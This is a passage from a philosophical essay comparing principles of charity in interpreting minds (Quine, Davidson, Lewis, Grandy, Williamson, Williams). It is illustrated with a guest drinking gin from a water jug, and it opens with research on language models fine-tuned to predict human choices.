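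Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, did a more thorough version of this test with smaller models they had fine-tuned on Centaur's training data. Across 27 experiments, the models kept 84% of their advantage over guessing without instructions. When Oh and Gobet then cut the instructions to a bare list of options and replaced the details of what participants saw and won with phrases such as "a shape" and "some points", the models did worse than guessing. So on average, the models relied on much of the same information as the participants and could not predict well from earlier choices alone.

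Oh and Gobet still deny that such models explain how people choose. They recommend using them to estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable at all, so that psychologists can see how much their theories are missing. They also found that good predictions didn't always carry over to new experiments. On the kinds of experiment they had been trained on, all 14 of their models beat the best model that hadn't been fine-tuned, but only three did on new ones.

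In The New York Times (2025), the cognitive scientist Gary Lupyan said that the goal was understanding rather than prediction. Marcel Binz, who led the work on Centaur, agreed that it did not yet point to a new theory of the mind, "at least not out of the box", but hoped that it would serve as a benchmark for new theories. His team has since tested Centaur on new tasks from a larger collection of experiments. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) reports that Centaur predicted people's responses better than the model it was fine-tuned from, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. This suggests that Centaur learned more than the quirks of its training data, but doesn't answer the objection that it explains nothing.

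The team's best answer to that objection is a case study in the original paper, which used Centaur to help find an explanation. In an earlier study, participants had chosen between two products after seeing whether each of four experts, some more reliable than others, rated them positively. A second language model, DeepSeek-R1, suggested that people choose the product with more positive ratings and follow the most reliable expert only if there is a tie. This strategy fit the choices better than the strategies in the earlier study, but much less well than Centaur did. It scored 181.7, compared with Centaur's 72.5 (lower is better).

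The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted well but the strategy had not. In all of these, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings, apparently because a more reliable expert had liked it. So the researchers replaced the tie-breaking rule with a weighted average of the two strategies. The new model scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur.

The new model's formula shows how the experts' ratings affect a choice, so a psychologist can see which ratings would have to change for someone to prefer the other product. Anyone could get similar answers by editing the transcript and running Centaur again, but only one case at a time, much as Dennett's Martians could work out what would have happened if the stockbroker had dialled with his other hand. The formula also makes the choices understandable, since it is reasonable to give more weight to experts who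 are more often right. But people might have made the same choices by weighing the ratings differently, and then Centaur's predictions could not show which method they used.

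## What can a principle of charity require?

An interpretation can predict everything a person does and still give him beliefs and desires that make no sense to us. Principles of charity rule out such interpretations, but philosophers disagree about how much sense a person has to make. The weakest principle requires only that his attitudes be coherent, while the strongest requires that he have good reasons for everything he believes and wants, as far as his behaviour allows.

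Suppose a thirsty man at a party fills a glass from a jug labelled "water". As a joke, the host has filled the jug with gin. The man says "There's water in this glass" and raises it to his lips. The obvious interpretation is that he wants water and wrongly believes he has some. But his words and movements also fit three others:

- He uses the word "water" for gin. He wants gin, and rightly believes that he has a glass of it.
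- He thinks that labels are usually false, so he believes the glass holds gin. He wants gin and is lying about it.
- He believes that the liquid is an unusually clear kind of mud, and he craves mud for its own sake. He calls it water so that nobody will stop him drinking it.

If he spits the gin out, an interpreter can keep any of these by adding more beliefs and desires, for example that he enjoys pretending to be surprised.

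### Coherence

The least demanding principle requires only structural rationality, which means that a person's attitudes cohere with one another and with his actions, whatever those attitudes are about. The man shouldn't believe both that the glass holds water and that it doesn't. If he wants a drink more than anything else and thinks raising the glass is the way to get one, he should raise it. Chalmers says the most familiar version of interpretationism appeals to this means-end rationality. Stricter versions of the principle require the man's credences to obey the rules of probability and his actions to maximise expected utility, as in Lewis's condition of fit.

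All four interpretations of the man can pass this test. The mud-lover is as coherent as anyone else at the party.

### Truth

Neil Wilson introduced the phrase "principle of charity" in *Substances without Substrata* (1959), for a rule about names. He imagined someone called Charles making five statements about "Caesar": that he conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon, was murdered on the Ides of March, was addicted to a certain Latin construction, and was married to Boudica. Under this rule, Charles means the individual who makes the most of these statements true. Julius Caesar makes four true and Boudica's husband makes one true, so Charles means Julius Caesar and is wrong about the marriage. Siantonas (2023) points out in *Knowledge and Content* that this rule takes no account of whether Charles had any reason to say these things. He might have memorised a mixture of truths and falsehoods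 as a boy, and happened to forget most of the falsehoods.

*Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief* (Jackman 2003) extends Wilson's rule to every word in a person's language. On this version, the words mean whatever makes the speaker's commitments true, as far as possible. A person's commitments include everything he would assent to if asked, and whatever follows from it. We can't simply count them, because someone who thinks that John has exactly three dogs is also committed to his having more than one, more than two, fewer than four, and so on without end. Jackman instead gives more weight to commitments that the person would be slower to give up.

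If the man's word "water" meant gin, his remark would be true, but he would be wrong that water falls as rain and comes out of taps. An interpreter could instead take the word to mean "water, or the gin in this glass", which would make his remark true and still let him be right about rain and taps. But he is also committed to the claim that gin isn't water. If we told him what was in the jug, he would withdraw his remark and keep that claim. The claim therefore has more weight than the remark, and on Jackman's version the remark is false.

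W. V. O. Quine cited Wilson's rule in *Word and Object* (1960), but he asked for less. A linguist translating an unknown language, he said, should translate a word as "not" if adding it to a sentence turns the speakers' assent into dissent. If her translation makes the whole community contradict itself, she should suspect the translation, because "one's interlocutor's silliness, beyond a certain point, is less likely than bad translation". Quine later shortened this advice to "Save the obvious", by which he meant whatever nearly everyone would agree to without hesitation. Gin looks just like water, so it isn't obvious that the man's glass holds gin, and a translator has no reason to doubt that "water" means water. She might start to doubt it if he drank half the glass, praised the taste of juniper and still called it water.

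Davidson asked for more than Quine did. He thought we have no reason to count a creature as having beliefs, or as saying anything, unless we can find its beliefs "largely consistent and true by our own standards". This combines a demand for coherence with a demand for truth. Jackman complains that Davidson often failed to distinguish the two, though they serve different purposes. Assuming that a speaker is coherent can help us decide which sentences he holds true, while Wilson's sort of charity helps us work out what those sentences mean.

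Davidson requires an interpreter to assume that a speaker's beliefs are mostly true. Suppose Kurt says "Es regnet" when it is raining, and objects when somebody else says it on a dry day. An interpreter can take this as evidence that the sentence is true if and only if it is raining, but only by assuming that Kurt is usually right about the weather and by relying on her own view of it. At the party, a guest who trusted the label would think that the man with the glass was right. The host knows better, so he has to decide whether the man has made a mistake or means something else by "water".

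Davidson first wrote that an interpreter should maximise agreement with the speaker, but he soon preferred "optimise", because some mistakes are more likely than others. Davidson could easily accept that the man has mistaken gin for water. The man is right that he is holding a glass, that the label says "water" and that water quenches thirst. If he were wrong about all of that too, we would have little reason to think his mistake was about water. Gibson (2010), in *Freud, Modularity, and the Principle of Charity*, distinguishes a maximisation principle in Davidson's early papers, on which we should prefer whichever interpretation makes a speaker right most often, from a threshold principle, on which anyone who falls below a certain level has no beliefs.

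Davidson relied so heavily on truth in interpreting people that he doubted whether anyone had ever believed the earth was flat, since a person so wrong about the earth might not be thinking about the earth. Siantonas replies that Aristotle argued against several people who did believe it, and that the belief wasn't unreasonable until there was good evidence against it. This seems right, and it suggests that besides asking whether a person was right, we should also ask what he had reason to think, or what we would have thought in his place.

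### What we would have thought

Richard Grandy proposed the principle of humanity in *Reference, Meaning, and Belief* (1973), mainly because he thought it would help us predict what people do. Under this principle, we should prefer interpretations in which a person's beliefs and desires are connected to one another and to the world much as ours are. In practice, we ask what we would believe and want in that person's circumstances.

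If we had been thirsty and had poured a clear liquid from a jug labelled "water", we would have thought it was water. So we should attribute that belief to the man even though it is false. Davidson counts the man's mistake against this interpretation but holds that his other, true beliefs outweigh it. Grandy doesn't count it against the interpretation, because we would have made the same mistake.

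The principle of humanity can also favour unreasonable attitudes. Suppose we would hesitate to drink water from a clean glass if someone had written "poison" on it in front of us as a joke. We have no good reason to hesitate, but we may assume that the person we are interpreting would hesitate too.

### Knowledge

Timothy Williamson argued in *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007) that the correct interpretation of a person is the one that gives them the most knowledge. Siantonas uses a version of one of Williamson's examples to show how this differs from maximising truth. Someone who thinks he can read people's lives in their faces looks at a stranger, Elsie, and thinks "she is a nurse of mixed Greek and British ancestry". This is false of Elsie but happens to be true of Imogen, who is standing behind her, out of sight. To make his thought true, we would have to say it was about Imogen. But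 he can't know anything about a woman he has never seen, and he can at least know where Elsie is standing, so the interpretation that gives him the most knowledge is that he is thinking about Elsie.

Knowledge and truth again give different results in the case of the gin. If "water" meant gin in the man's language, he would take the label to mean that the jug held gin, and he would be right. But he would be right by luck, since whoever wrote the label meant water. This interpretation would therefore give him one more true belief but no more knowledge.

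On Williamson's principle, the man gets no credit for trusting the label, because he didn't gain any knowledge by doing so. Siantonas proposes instead that the correct interpretation is the one on which a person is best disposed to know things. He compares someone who reads the timetable boards at a railway station with someone who listens in on the staff. Reading the boards is the better way to learn when the trains leave, even though the boards may sometimes be wrong when the staff are right. Reading labels is likewise a good way to learn what is in a jug. This seems a better account of the man's mistake, since it treats the sensible way he formed his belief as a reason to favour the obvious interpretation.

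### Lewis's three limits

In 1974 Lewis suggested a principle of charity quite close to Grandy's. Some single method of learning from evidence should lead both us and Karl, the person being interpreted, to roughly the beliefs we each hold, given everything we have each experienced. We and Karl should also share some basic values. Elliott explains that Lewis later used what he called principles of humanity mainly to choose between interpretations that fit a person's behaviour equally well. In *Reduction of Mind* (1994) he described three limits that common-sense psychology places on what people believe and want.

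**Basic desires.** A basic desire is a desire for something for its own sake. Lewis thought that "a bedrock craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible", though he allowed that there is no arguing about tastes. Wanting mud to make a pot or win a bet is not odd, but the mud-lover at the party has no further purpose, so this limit counts against that interpretation.

**Plausibility before evidence.** People find some hypotheses more credible than others before they have any evidence, and this affects what they conclude from the evidence they get. Suppose that before the man reads the label, he thinks the jug is equally likely to hold water or gin. On the obvious interpretation, he also thinks that a jug of water would be labelled "water" 95% of the time and a jug of gin only 5% of the time. When he reads the label, his credence that the jug holds water rises to 0.95. On the interpretation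 that makes him a liar, these percentages are reversed, so his credence falls to 0.05.

The man updates his credences by the same rule on both interpretations, so structural rationality doesn't favour either. Lewis's limit favours the obvious interpretation, unless he has learned from experience to distrust labels. It also counts against the interpretation on which Karl starts out nearly certain that nothing exists outside his bubble.

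**Gerrymandered contents.** Lewis also thought that some things are too contrived to be what a person believes or wants. The standard example uses "grue", a word invented by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Let's say that an object is grue if it is green and examined before 2050, or blue and not examined before 2050. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. But someone who expected all other emeralds to be grue would expect any not examined before 2050 to be blue. We shouldn't interpret people as expecting this merely because it is consistent with everything they have said about emeralds.

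Elliott's example of a gerrymandered desire is to have a long life unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case to live for an even number of weeks. Interpreting "water" as "water, or the gin in this glass" is gerrymandered too, so Lewis could reject it without asking which commitments the man would give up.

This limit depends on a distinction between natural properties, such as being green, and contrived ones, such as being grue. According to *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, Lewis treated the distinction as more or less primitive, meaning he didn't define it in other terms. Many commentators focus on this part of his view, but Elliott thinks it isn't particularly essential.

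All three limits are presumptions, which other facts about a person can override. How easily they can be overridden matters when an agent is irrational or very unlike us.

### Good reasons for everything

Williams demands more. On his basic theory, as Pautz describes it in *The Metaphysics of Representation, by J. Robert G. Williams*, the correct interpretation is the one that makes the most rational sense of a person, given what she perceives and how she is disposed to act. This rationality is substantive, so besides having coherent attitudes, she should believe and want what she has good reason to, as far as this is compatible with her experience and behaviour. Williams's main argument for this requirement is that weaker principles fail to rule out enough interpretations.

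The man at the party has good reason to trust the label, and his thirst gives him good reason to want water. The obvious interpretation therefore makes him entirely reasonable, even though he is wrong.

Suppose someone suggests that the man has no opinion about what is in the glass, and is drinking from it because any cold liquid will do. This suggestion is coherent and breaks none of Lewis's three limits. Williams can reject it only if the man ought to believe that the glass holds water, not merely if he may believe it. The right theory of rational belief therefore has to be what Williams calls "intolerantly" anti-sceptical, meaning that it is irrational to suspend judgement in ordinary cases like this one. He leaves most of that theory's other details open.

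Siantonas raises a difficulty about what it means to have a good reason. There are 21 prime numbers between 100 and 200, which follows from principles of arithmetic that most people grasp. In one sense, then, everyone has a conclusive reason to believe it. But we shouldn't attribute the belief to a man who has never tried to work it out. Siantonas suggests that Williams should count a belief as rational only if the person holds it for good reasons. The man at the party would pass this test, because he bases his belief that the glass holds water on the label.

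### From weak to strong

We can order several of these principles by what else each rules out. The examples in the table assume that another interpretation fits the man's behaviour just as well.

| Standard | Example of what it rules out |
|---|---|
| Structural rationality | He believes that the glass holds water and that it doesn't |
| Quine: no silly errors | He has drunk half the gin and still thinks it is water |
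| Lewis: three limits | He craves mud for its own sake |
| Grandy: what we would think and want | He reads the label and has no opinion about what is in the glass |
| Williams: good reasons for everything | He is afraid of clean water because someone wrote "poison" on the glass as a joke |

The order is only approximate. Lewis sometimes went beyond the three limits. For example, he wrote that a person's attitudes should be ones we would deem reasonable for someone who had lived that person's life. That requirement is closer to Williams's than to those in the middle of the table.

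The principles of Wilson, Davidson and Williamson don't fit into this order because they also call for interpreting people as being right. Being perfectly reasonable doesn't guarantee being right, and careless people are sometimes right by luck. Williamson asks for the most in any single case because he asks for knowledge, which requires both truth and a good way of reaching it.

These philosophers also had different aims. Quine and Grandy were mostly giving advice to translators, though Grandy let his readers decide how far his principle also explained what makes a translation correct. Jackman thinks that Quine's principle began as a rule of thumb for discovering facts about meaning that don't depend on the principle. Gibson argues that Quine meant it as a condition on having attitudes at all. Davidson wanted to know both how we can understand a speaker and what makes the speaker's words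 mean what they do. Wilson wrote as if he were investigating what Charles meant, but he was really asking how words connect with things. Lewis, Williamson and Williams were trying to say what makes it true that a person has a certain belief.

This affects how we should treat cases where a principle seems to give the wrong answer. A useful method can have exceptions, but as Jackman notes, an exception to an account of what words mean is a counterexample to it. Suppose the man at the party was lying and had wanted gin. If charity is only a method, an interpreter who thought he wanted water followed a sensible procedure and was unlucky. If Williams is right, he could have been lying only if something in his experience or dispositions makes that the most rational interpretation of him. Perhaps he had seen the host fill the jug, or would have put the glass down if someone had convinced him it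 held water.

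## Why might explanation need more charity than prediction?

Williams thinks that the correct interpretation of a person makes her as reasonable as her experience and behaviour allow. Someone who only wants to predict her may see no need for so much charity. One argument for it is that a correct interpretation also has to explain what she does:

1. Conflicting interpretations of an agent can predict everything it does and would do equally well.
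2. Several of these may make the agent perfectly coherent, so structural rationality doesn't tell us which one is correct.
3. A correct interpretation must explain the agent's behaviour, and to do this it must show the agent responding to good reasons.
4. So the correct interpretation is the one that makes the agent most substantively rational.

In an example of Pautz's, an enemy throws a rock at Sally, an ancestor of ours who lived before language, and she steps out of its path. The obvious interpretation is that she believes the rock is coming towards her and doesn't want it to hit her. She might instead believe that it is moving away, want it to hit and hurt her, and think it will magically turn round and do so if she steps aside. She would step aside on either interpretation, and in both cases she would be doing what she thinks will get her what she wants. But only the obvious interpretation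 shows her responding to good reasons, because she can see the rock coming and has no reason to want the pain.

### How much of the argument is Williams's?

Williams defends steps 1, 2 and 4, though he talks of "rationalising" actions rather than predicting them. In a 2015 Imperfect Cognitions interview, *The Nature of Representation*, he says that "wild and crazy" interpretations can rationalise what an agent does just as well as sensible ones can. His proof about Karl's bubble supports steps 1 and 2.

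Step 3 is a reconstruction, since Williams doesn't contrast predicting Karl's actions with explaining them. When Karl hits the seesaw to get the banknotes, Williams even says that "either rationalization can explain the action", including the one on which Karl believes in a void. He must mean "explain" in a weak sense, on which we explain an action by finding any beliefs and desires that would make it the thing to do. He argues for step 4 more directly. Coherence leaves too many interpretations, so we need a further constraint, and substantive rationality gives plausible results. Pautz says that Williams offers no "master argument" beyond this.

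Williams does leave room for step 3. He says in *Normative Reference Magnets* that the correct interpretation is the one that "best accounts for" how an agent is disposed to act given its experience, and that theories disagree about what the best account is. He thinks the best account is the one on which the agent responds as it should to good reasons. A man who eats mud because he craves it for its own sake doesn't do this. The mud may contain a mineral he needs, which would be a good reason to eat it, but that isn't his reason. The same is true of a man who cares about his future except for what happens to him on Tuesdays. He would accept agony next Tuesday to avoid a pinprick on Wednesday, and he could be coherent about it, but he has no good reason to treat Tuesdays differently.

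### Explaining why Karl hit the seesaw

On the swapped interpretation, Karl hit the seesaw because he thought it would make him rich in a void world, the only kind of world where he wants to be rich. We can then ask why he thinks the world is void, and why he wants money only if it is. His experience has been ordinary, and money would be no more useful to him in a void. So the explanation ends with a belief and a desire he has no reason to have. On the sensible interpretation, he has good reasons for both.

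Karl would have exactly the same evidence in a normal world and in the void world that matches it. If he started out thinking the two equally likely, conditionalisation would always leave them equally likely, so his evidence may seem unable to favour the normal world. Williams answers that there is more to having a reason than conditionalisation captures. After finding 500 green emeralds, you have a reason, on any normal view of evidence, to expect the next ones to be green and no reason to expect them to be grue. Someone who accepts this can say that Karl's experience gives him a reason to believe in a world that carries on beyond his bubble. Step 3 therefore depends on facts about what is a reason for what, which we can't get from the rules of coherence.

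Williams appeals to explanation in a different way, to deal with interpretations that twist an agent's concepts. Suppose we interpret Sally's concept of a certain ball as standing for the spot one metre north of it, and her concept of red as standing for being one metre north of something red. Her thought that the ball is red is then true if and only if that spot is one metre north of something red, which is the case exactly when the ball is red. If we twisted all her concepts to match, each of her thoughts would be true in the same circumstances as before, and we would make the same predictions about her.

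Williams (2021) says in *Reply to Critics* that such bizarre properties "are not fit to feature in genuine explanations". He means Sally's explanations of the world, not our explanations of Sally. She uses her concepts to work out why things happen. If those concepts stood for bizarre properties, her hypotheses would be bad explanations and it would be less reasonable for her to believe them, so the ordinary interpretation makes her more rational.

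The philosopher Imogen Dickie objected that this works only in worlds where the properties people think about help explain what happens. Suppose Sally sees several red balls turn upwards in flight and concludes that all red balls do. In fact a demon is hitting them with a tennis racquet whenever it likes. Colour explains nothing in this world, so being red explains the balls' flight no better than its twisted counterpart does. Yet when Sally watches a ball, she is surely thinking about that ball and its colour.

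Williams replies that Sally's conclusion is false but reasonable, because she reasoned well from misleading data. A good explanation must predict the data, be as simple as possible and use the right kind of properties, but it needn't be true. He admits that this depends on whether redness is still the right kind of property in a world where it does nothing. He argues that it is, because a reasonable method only has to lead to the truth in normal worlds, and the demon's world isn't normal even for those who live there. But his argument depends partly on defining a normal world as one where every property of the right kind does some explaining, and Dickie has little reason to accept that definition.

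### Must an explanation cite good reasons?

People often act for bad reasons, and we can still explain what they do. A swindler robs pensioners because he wants their money and doesn't care what happens to them. Chalmers notes that we have very little trouble imagining or interpreting people with no morals. He thinks it is only a little harder to imagine someone who expects the future to be unlike the past, but much harder to imagine someone who rejects the simplest deductions or avoids whatever would get her what she wants. He concludes that structural rationality matters much more to our idea of an agent than morality or induction, and he doubts that morality or induction helps determine what anyone believes.

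Williams can reply that his theory allows for swindlers. It only requires us to interpret people as being as reasonable as their behaviour permits, and the behaviour of a man who would rob anyone he could safely rob doesn't permit a kind interpretation. This reply protects step 4 from the example but not step 3, because if we can explain the swindler's behaviour by his bad reasons, then explaining behaviour doesn't require good ones.

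A weaker version of step 3 is more plausible. Both interpretations of Karl give him the same brain, so either can include any physical cause of his behaviour. They differ only in whether he also has good reasons for what he believes and wants. If that is the only difference, the sensible interpretation explains everything the swapped one does and also shows the point of what he did. This argument relies on Dray's view that seeing the point of an action is part of explaining it. Hempel would have said that the sensible interpretation makes Karl look better without explaining any more of his behaviour.

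The weaker version gives us a reason to prefer the more reasonable of two otherwise equally good interpretations. Elliott reads Lewis as asking for little more than this, since his principles of humanity were mainly for breaking ties. Williams says Lewis wanted to make agents as rational as possible, which Elliott calls a myth. Lewis warned against making people out to be more rational than they are, and thought that in everyday psychology we credit them with only "a modicum of rationality".

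Williams's and Lewis's standards can give different results. Suppose a woman decides to buy a £200 watch after seeing one for £900. The £900 watch may have made the other seem cheap, or she may have taken it as evidence of what good watches cost. If both interpretations fit everything she would do, Williams should choose the second, because it makes her more reasonable. Lewis could choose the first if he thought that people are usually swayed by such comparisons. Both standards count against the interpretation on which Karl believes in a void, so his case doesn't show that we need the stronger standard.

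Williams also uses moral beliefs to argue for the stronger standard. He imagines two communities that blame people for doing what they call "wrong". In Utilitas, people blame anyone who could have produced more pleasure by acting differently. In Kantopia, they blame anyone who acts in a way they couldn't will everyone to act. If we tried to make everyone's beliefs true, we would say that "wrong" means something different in each place. But if someone from Kantopia says that killing an innocent person to save many lives is wrong, and someone from Utilitas says it isn't, they seem to be disagreeing. Williams can explain this because he thinks it is reasonable to blame people only for what really is wrong, so the interpretation that makes both communities most reasonable is that they are both talking about real wrongness. None of Lewis's three limits has this result. Williams accepts that anyone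 who thinks the two communities mean different things by "wrong" can treat the example as an objection to his theory.

### Does prediction need charity too?

In Grandy's view, we interpret people to predict and explain what they do. We have no detailed theory of their minds that would let us calculate this, so we use ourselves as a model, imagining that we have their beliefs and desires and seeing what we would do. If an interpretation connects a person's attitudes in a way too bizarre for us to imagine, we can't use it to predict anything.

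His example is a guest who arrives at a party and says "The man with a martini is a philosopher". The man in front of the guest isn't a philosopher and has water in his martini glass. The only person drinking a martini is a philosopher who is out of sight. To make the remark true, we would have to take it to be about the hidden man. But we can better predict whom the guest will ask about Plato by imagining what the guest sees.

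Later work supports Grandy's account of how people predict each other. The idea that we understand others by simulating their mental states in ourselves has a long history, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation*, and Robert Gordon traces it to David Hume. In *Rethinking the Simulation Theory*, Gordon (2025) suggests that we save mental effort by reusing the system that plans our own actions to guess other people's goals.

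This shows that we need charity to make predictions, but not that only charitable interpretations yield them. Simple multiplication is enough to work out from the swapped interpretation that Karl will hit the seesaw. The interpretation is also easy to simulate, since you would hit the seesaw too if you thought there was nothing beyond the horizon and wanted money anyway. But we can't easily imagine coming to believe in a void after a life like Karl's. So Grandy's method rules out the swapped interpretation only if we start from Karl's evidence instead of from the beliefs the interpretation gives him.

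Dennett's view has a similar gap. He thinks we can't predict people without first assuming that they believe and want what they should. Curry's *Interpretivism and norms* (2020) explains that Dennett and Davidson agree about this but disagree about what charity is for. Dennett thinks we evolved to treat others as rational because doing so helped us predict them, so we should attribute whatever beliefs and desires predict best. Davidson thought the aim was to make people intelligible, and called the issue of prediction "something of a red herring". If Dennett is right, we need charity to find an interpretation that predicts well, but charity gives us no reason to choose between two that already predict everything.

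Lewis also connected charity with prediction. In a 1993 letter that Elliott quotes, he says that everyday psychology first distinguishes more rational people from less rational ones and then predicts that people will be fairly rational. This suggests that charity is simply part of a good theory of human beings. But we couldn't watch Karl to test the prediction that his beliefs about distant stars are reasonable, because he would behave the same way if he believed there was a void instead.

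Prediction therefore needs less charity the more we know. Someone who has seen Karl hit one seesaw will make much better guesses about what he does next if she assumes that he is reasonable. As she learns more about how he would behave in other situations, the assumption improves her guesses less. It doesn't improve them at all once she is choosing between interpretations that agree about what he would do in every situation.

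### Could simplicity do the work instead?

When two theories predict equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. A defender of the predictive criterion could choose between interpretations in the same way, without asking whether the agent is reasonable.

Preferring simpler interpretations is a good way to rule out twisted concepts, since "one metre north of something red" takes longer to say than "red". It doesn't help when the perverse interpretation is as short as the obvious one. Pautz (2021) imagines Sally picking a ripe tomato from a vine. It is equally simple to say that she believes there is a tomato there and wants to eat it, or that she believes there is a chunk of mud there and wants to eat that.

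In Karl's case, simplicity may favour the wrong interpretation. The sensible interpretation of his choice used eight numbers, but we can predict it from just two, the values he gives to hitting the seesaw and to leaving it. We could state only those two and say that he has no opinion about anything beyond his bubble.

One could object that this description isn't shorter, because we would have to say where his bubble ends. That may be right, but it depends on the language we use. Suppose we had a word "bleen" for things that are blue and examined before 2050, or green and not examined before then. In a language whose basic colour words were "grue" and "bleen", it would take longer to define "green" than "grue". Lewis's solution was to measure how far each property is from those of fundamental physics. Williams thinks this is hard to apply to beliefs unless they are made up of parts, as sentences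 are of words. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann have also proved that simplicity is not enough for agents that may be irrational.

Williams also uses simplicity, but in a different role. It is reasonable to prefer simple hypotheses that use the right kind of properties, so an interpretation that makes Sally reasonable will usually have her prefer them. He thinks this explains why people usually turn out to be thinking about properties like green rather than ones like grue.

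### Could perception do it?

Sally can see a tomato in front of her, which suggests a simpler way to rule out the mud interpretation. Williams already holds that what her perceptions represent doesn't depend on charity. On this view, one of her inner states represents something red and round because its biological function is to be produced by red, round things. Chalmers asks why her beliefs can't get their contents from her perceptions. If they did, we wouldn't need to assume that she is substantively rational.

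He argues that this would solve the bubble puzzle too. Suppose Sally's bubble extends 100 metres, and she can see that two trees are one metre apart. If she can think of the same distance, she can put many such distances together and think about something 200 metres away. She would then have definite beliefs about what lies outside her bubble.

Williams replies that we can twist distances as well. One twisted relation is the same as being one metre apart inside the bubble but different outside it. Every event that has ever produced Sally's perception of the trees involves both relations, so it is hard to see how the perception's function could be to detect only one of them. We can even enlarge the bubble to include everywhere her ancestors lived, so that natural selection couldn't have favoured detecting one over the other. Williams allows that a better theory of perception might solve the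 problem, and he sees a choice between looking for one and relying on rationality.

If Chalmers is right, the argument from explanation fails at the last step, because something other than good reasons would show which interpretation is correct. But his solution works best for creatures whose thoughts and perceptions have parts, such as a part that represents distance. Williams wants a theory that also covers creatures that think with something more like maps, and perhaps octopuses, aliens and future AI systems.

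### What the reasons depend on

A machine that looks up all its replies in a table can seem to respond to good reasons as well as anyone. Williams originally excluded such machines by requiring each of an agent's beliefs to correspond to a separate inner state. Pautz objected that this excludes too much. A twin of yours might have the same experiences and dispositions as you, but a brain that is a network that doesn't divide into separate states. If you switched between the two kinds of brain every hour, you wouldn't notice, and it is hard to believe that you would keep losing all your beliefs.

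Williams accepted this and changed his theory. He now says that we should first find the interpretations that suit the way the creature works inside, and then use charity to choose the most reasonable of them. The table still doesn't share Sally's beliefs, because it works so differently from her that no interpretation that suits her also suits it.

Pautz also thinks Sally has a reason to believe there is something red and round in front of her because that is how it looks to her, whatever the biological function of her inner states. Williams says that an exact duplicate of Sally, formed by chance in a lifeless world, has no reason to believe there is a tomato in front of her, because nothing in her has a function. Pautz's view implies that the duplicate does have a reason, since everything looks the same to her as it does to Sally.

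Pautz thinks consciousness could also explain what makes some desires reasonable, which Williams says little about. If pain by its nature gives us a reason to want it to stop, the interpretation on which Sally wants the rock to hurt her makes her unreasonable. It would also be no accident that people in terrible pain tend to want it to stop, because on the most reasonable interpretation they do, unless their behaviour counts against it. This is a better argument for strong charity than Williams's own, because it explains a connection that otherwise looks like a coincidence.

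The reasons a creature has may also limit what it can believe. Pautz doubts that Sally could believe there are at least 1,920,762,973 people on Earth without a language, because nothing she could experience or do would give her that belief rather than another. Williams imagines a creature without language that remembers each sheep entering a pen and shuts the gate after the eleventh. He thinks it could do the same with millions if its memory were good enough.

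Williams's account relies on facts about which beliefs and actions are justified, and he doesn't explain those facts. In a summary of his book, he calls them a "new basic ingredient", alongside the physical facts and facts about biological function. Pautz notes that Williams allows these facts to depend on physical ones but doesn't try to say how. Chalmers thinks that a fully naturalistic account of belief would then need a naturalistic account of rationality, which is "a huge task in itself if it's possible at all". He prefers to ask which interpretation makes a thinker's key inferences valid, since whether an inference preserves truth isn't a question about what anyone ought to think. Williams replies that this would require a list of key inferences for every concept, and that he has no idea how to produce one for "cat" or "carburettor".

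Leaving these facts unexplained isn't necessarily a fault, since every theory takes something as given, and Williams could still be right about how belief depends on reasons. But Lewis had asked how the physical facts about Karl determine what he believes, and Williams answers only part of that question. His answer would also be circular if what people have reason to do always depended on what they already want, because he uses facts about reasons to determine what they want. Lewis avoids both problems by treating "rational" as a descriptive term of everyday psychology, like "hungry". But this means Lewis can't say that Karl ought to have the attitudes he has, only that they are the kind people normally have.

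### The priest and the deacon

Curry argues that attributions of belief have many aims, not just the one or two assumed so far. He imagines a churchgoer who has doubts about the resurrection. Her priest and her deacon agree about everything she does, feels and thinks from moment to moment. The deacon takes her at her word when she says she is "not so sure about the whole Easter thing", and concludes that she doesn't believe in it. The priest concludes that she does, because she comes to Mass every Sunday and professes her faith there. Curry thinks it isn't obvious that either is mistaken.

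Curry draws on psychological research suggesting that people follow many different norms when they attribute beliefs, and that these norms vary between cultures. If so, neither predicting people nor making sense of them is the only purpose of attributing beliefs. He concludes that interpretationists should stop looking for one norm that makes interpretations correct. What the churchgoer believes may depend on whose model of belief we use.

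This is a serious problem for anyone who bases step 3 on what people want from an interpretation. It is less serious for Williams, who asks what makes an attribution true. People could have many reasons for judging someone's health, but those reasons wouldn't change her temperature. Davidson would have rejected the comparison, since he thought that the need to make people intelligible sets beliefs apart from physical properties like temperature. The churchgoer is also a borderline case, and the priest and the deacon would presumably agree about simpler beliefs, such as her belief that the church has a roof.

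### Similarity and simulation

After his book, Williams compared theories of what makes an interpretation correct with theories of how we use limited information to work out what someone else thinks. An abstract of his talk, posted on the website of the ILLC, a research institute for logic and language in Amsterdam, describes two pairs of theories.

The first pair combines the view that the correct interpretation makes a person's beliefs as true as possible with the method of assuming that other people think as we do. Williams connects them using work on degrees of accuracy. For example, we can score a credence of x that it will rain as (1 − x)² if it does rain and x² if it doesn't, so lower scores mean greater accuracy. If your own credence is 0.7, you should expect a credence of x to score 0.7(1 − x)² + 0.3x². This is 0.25 when x is 0.5 or 0.9, and reaches its minimum of 0.21 when x is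 0.7. So if you want to attribute the most accurate credence to someone, and have only your own opinion to go on, you should attribute your own credence.

The second pair combines simulation with the view that the correct interpretation makes a person as substantively rational as possible. To simulate someone, you imagine being in her position and work out what to think and do there. Williams connects the two by drawing on work that links plans to judgements about what people ought to do. If you imagine having seen a bad forecast and plan to take an umbrella, you have in effect judged that taking one is the reasonable thing to do in that situation.

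Assuming that someone thinks as you do can lead to a different prediction than simulating their position. Consider a host who has filled a water jug with gin as a joke. If he assumes that his guest thinks as he does, he will expect the guest to know that the jug contains gin. If he imagines reading the label without having played the joke, he will expect the guest to think it contains water. Simulation works better here. People use it to make predictions, although Williams pairs it with a principle that goes beyond what prediction requires.

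But people who simulate others also project their own faults onto them. A host who feared the clean glass marked "poison" would expect even a perfectly reasonable guest to fear it.

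## What if the agent is irrational or very unlike us?

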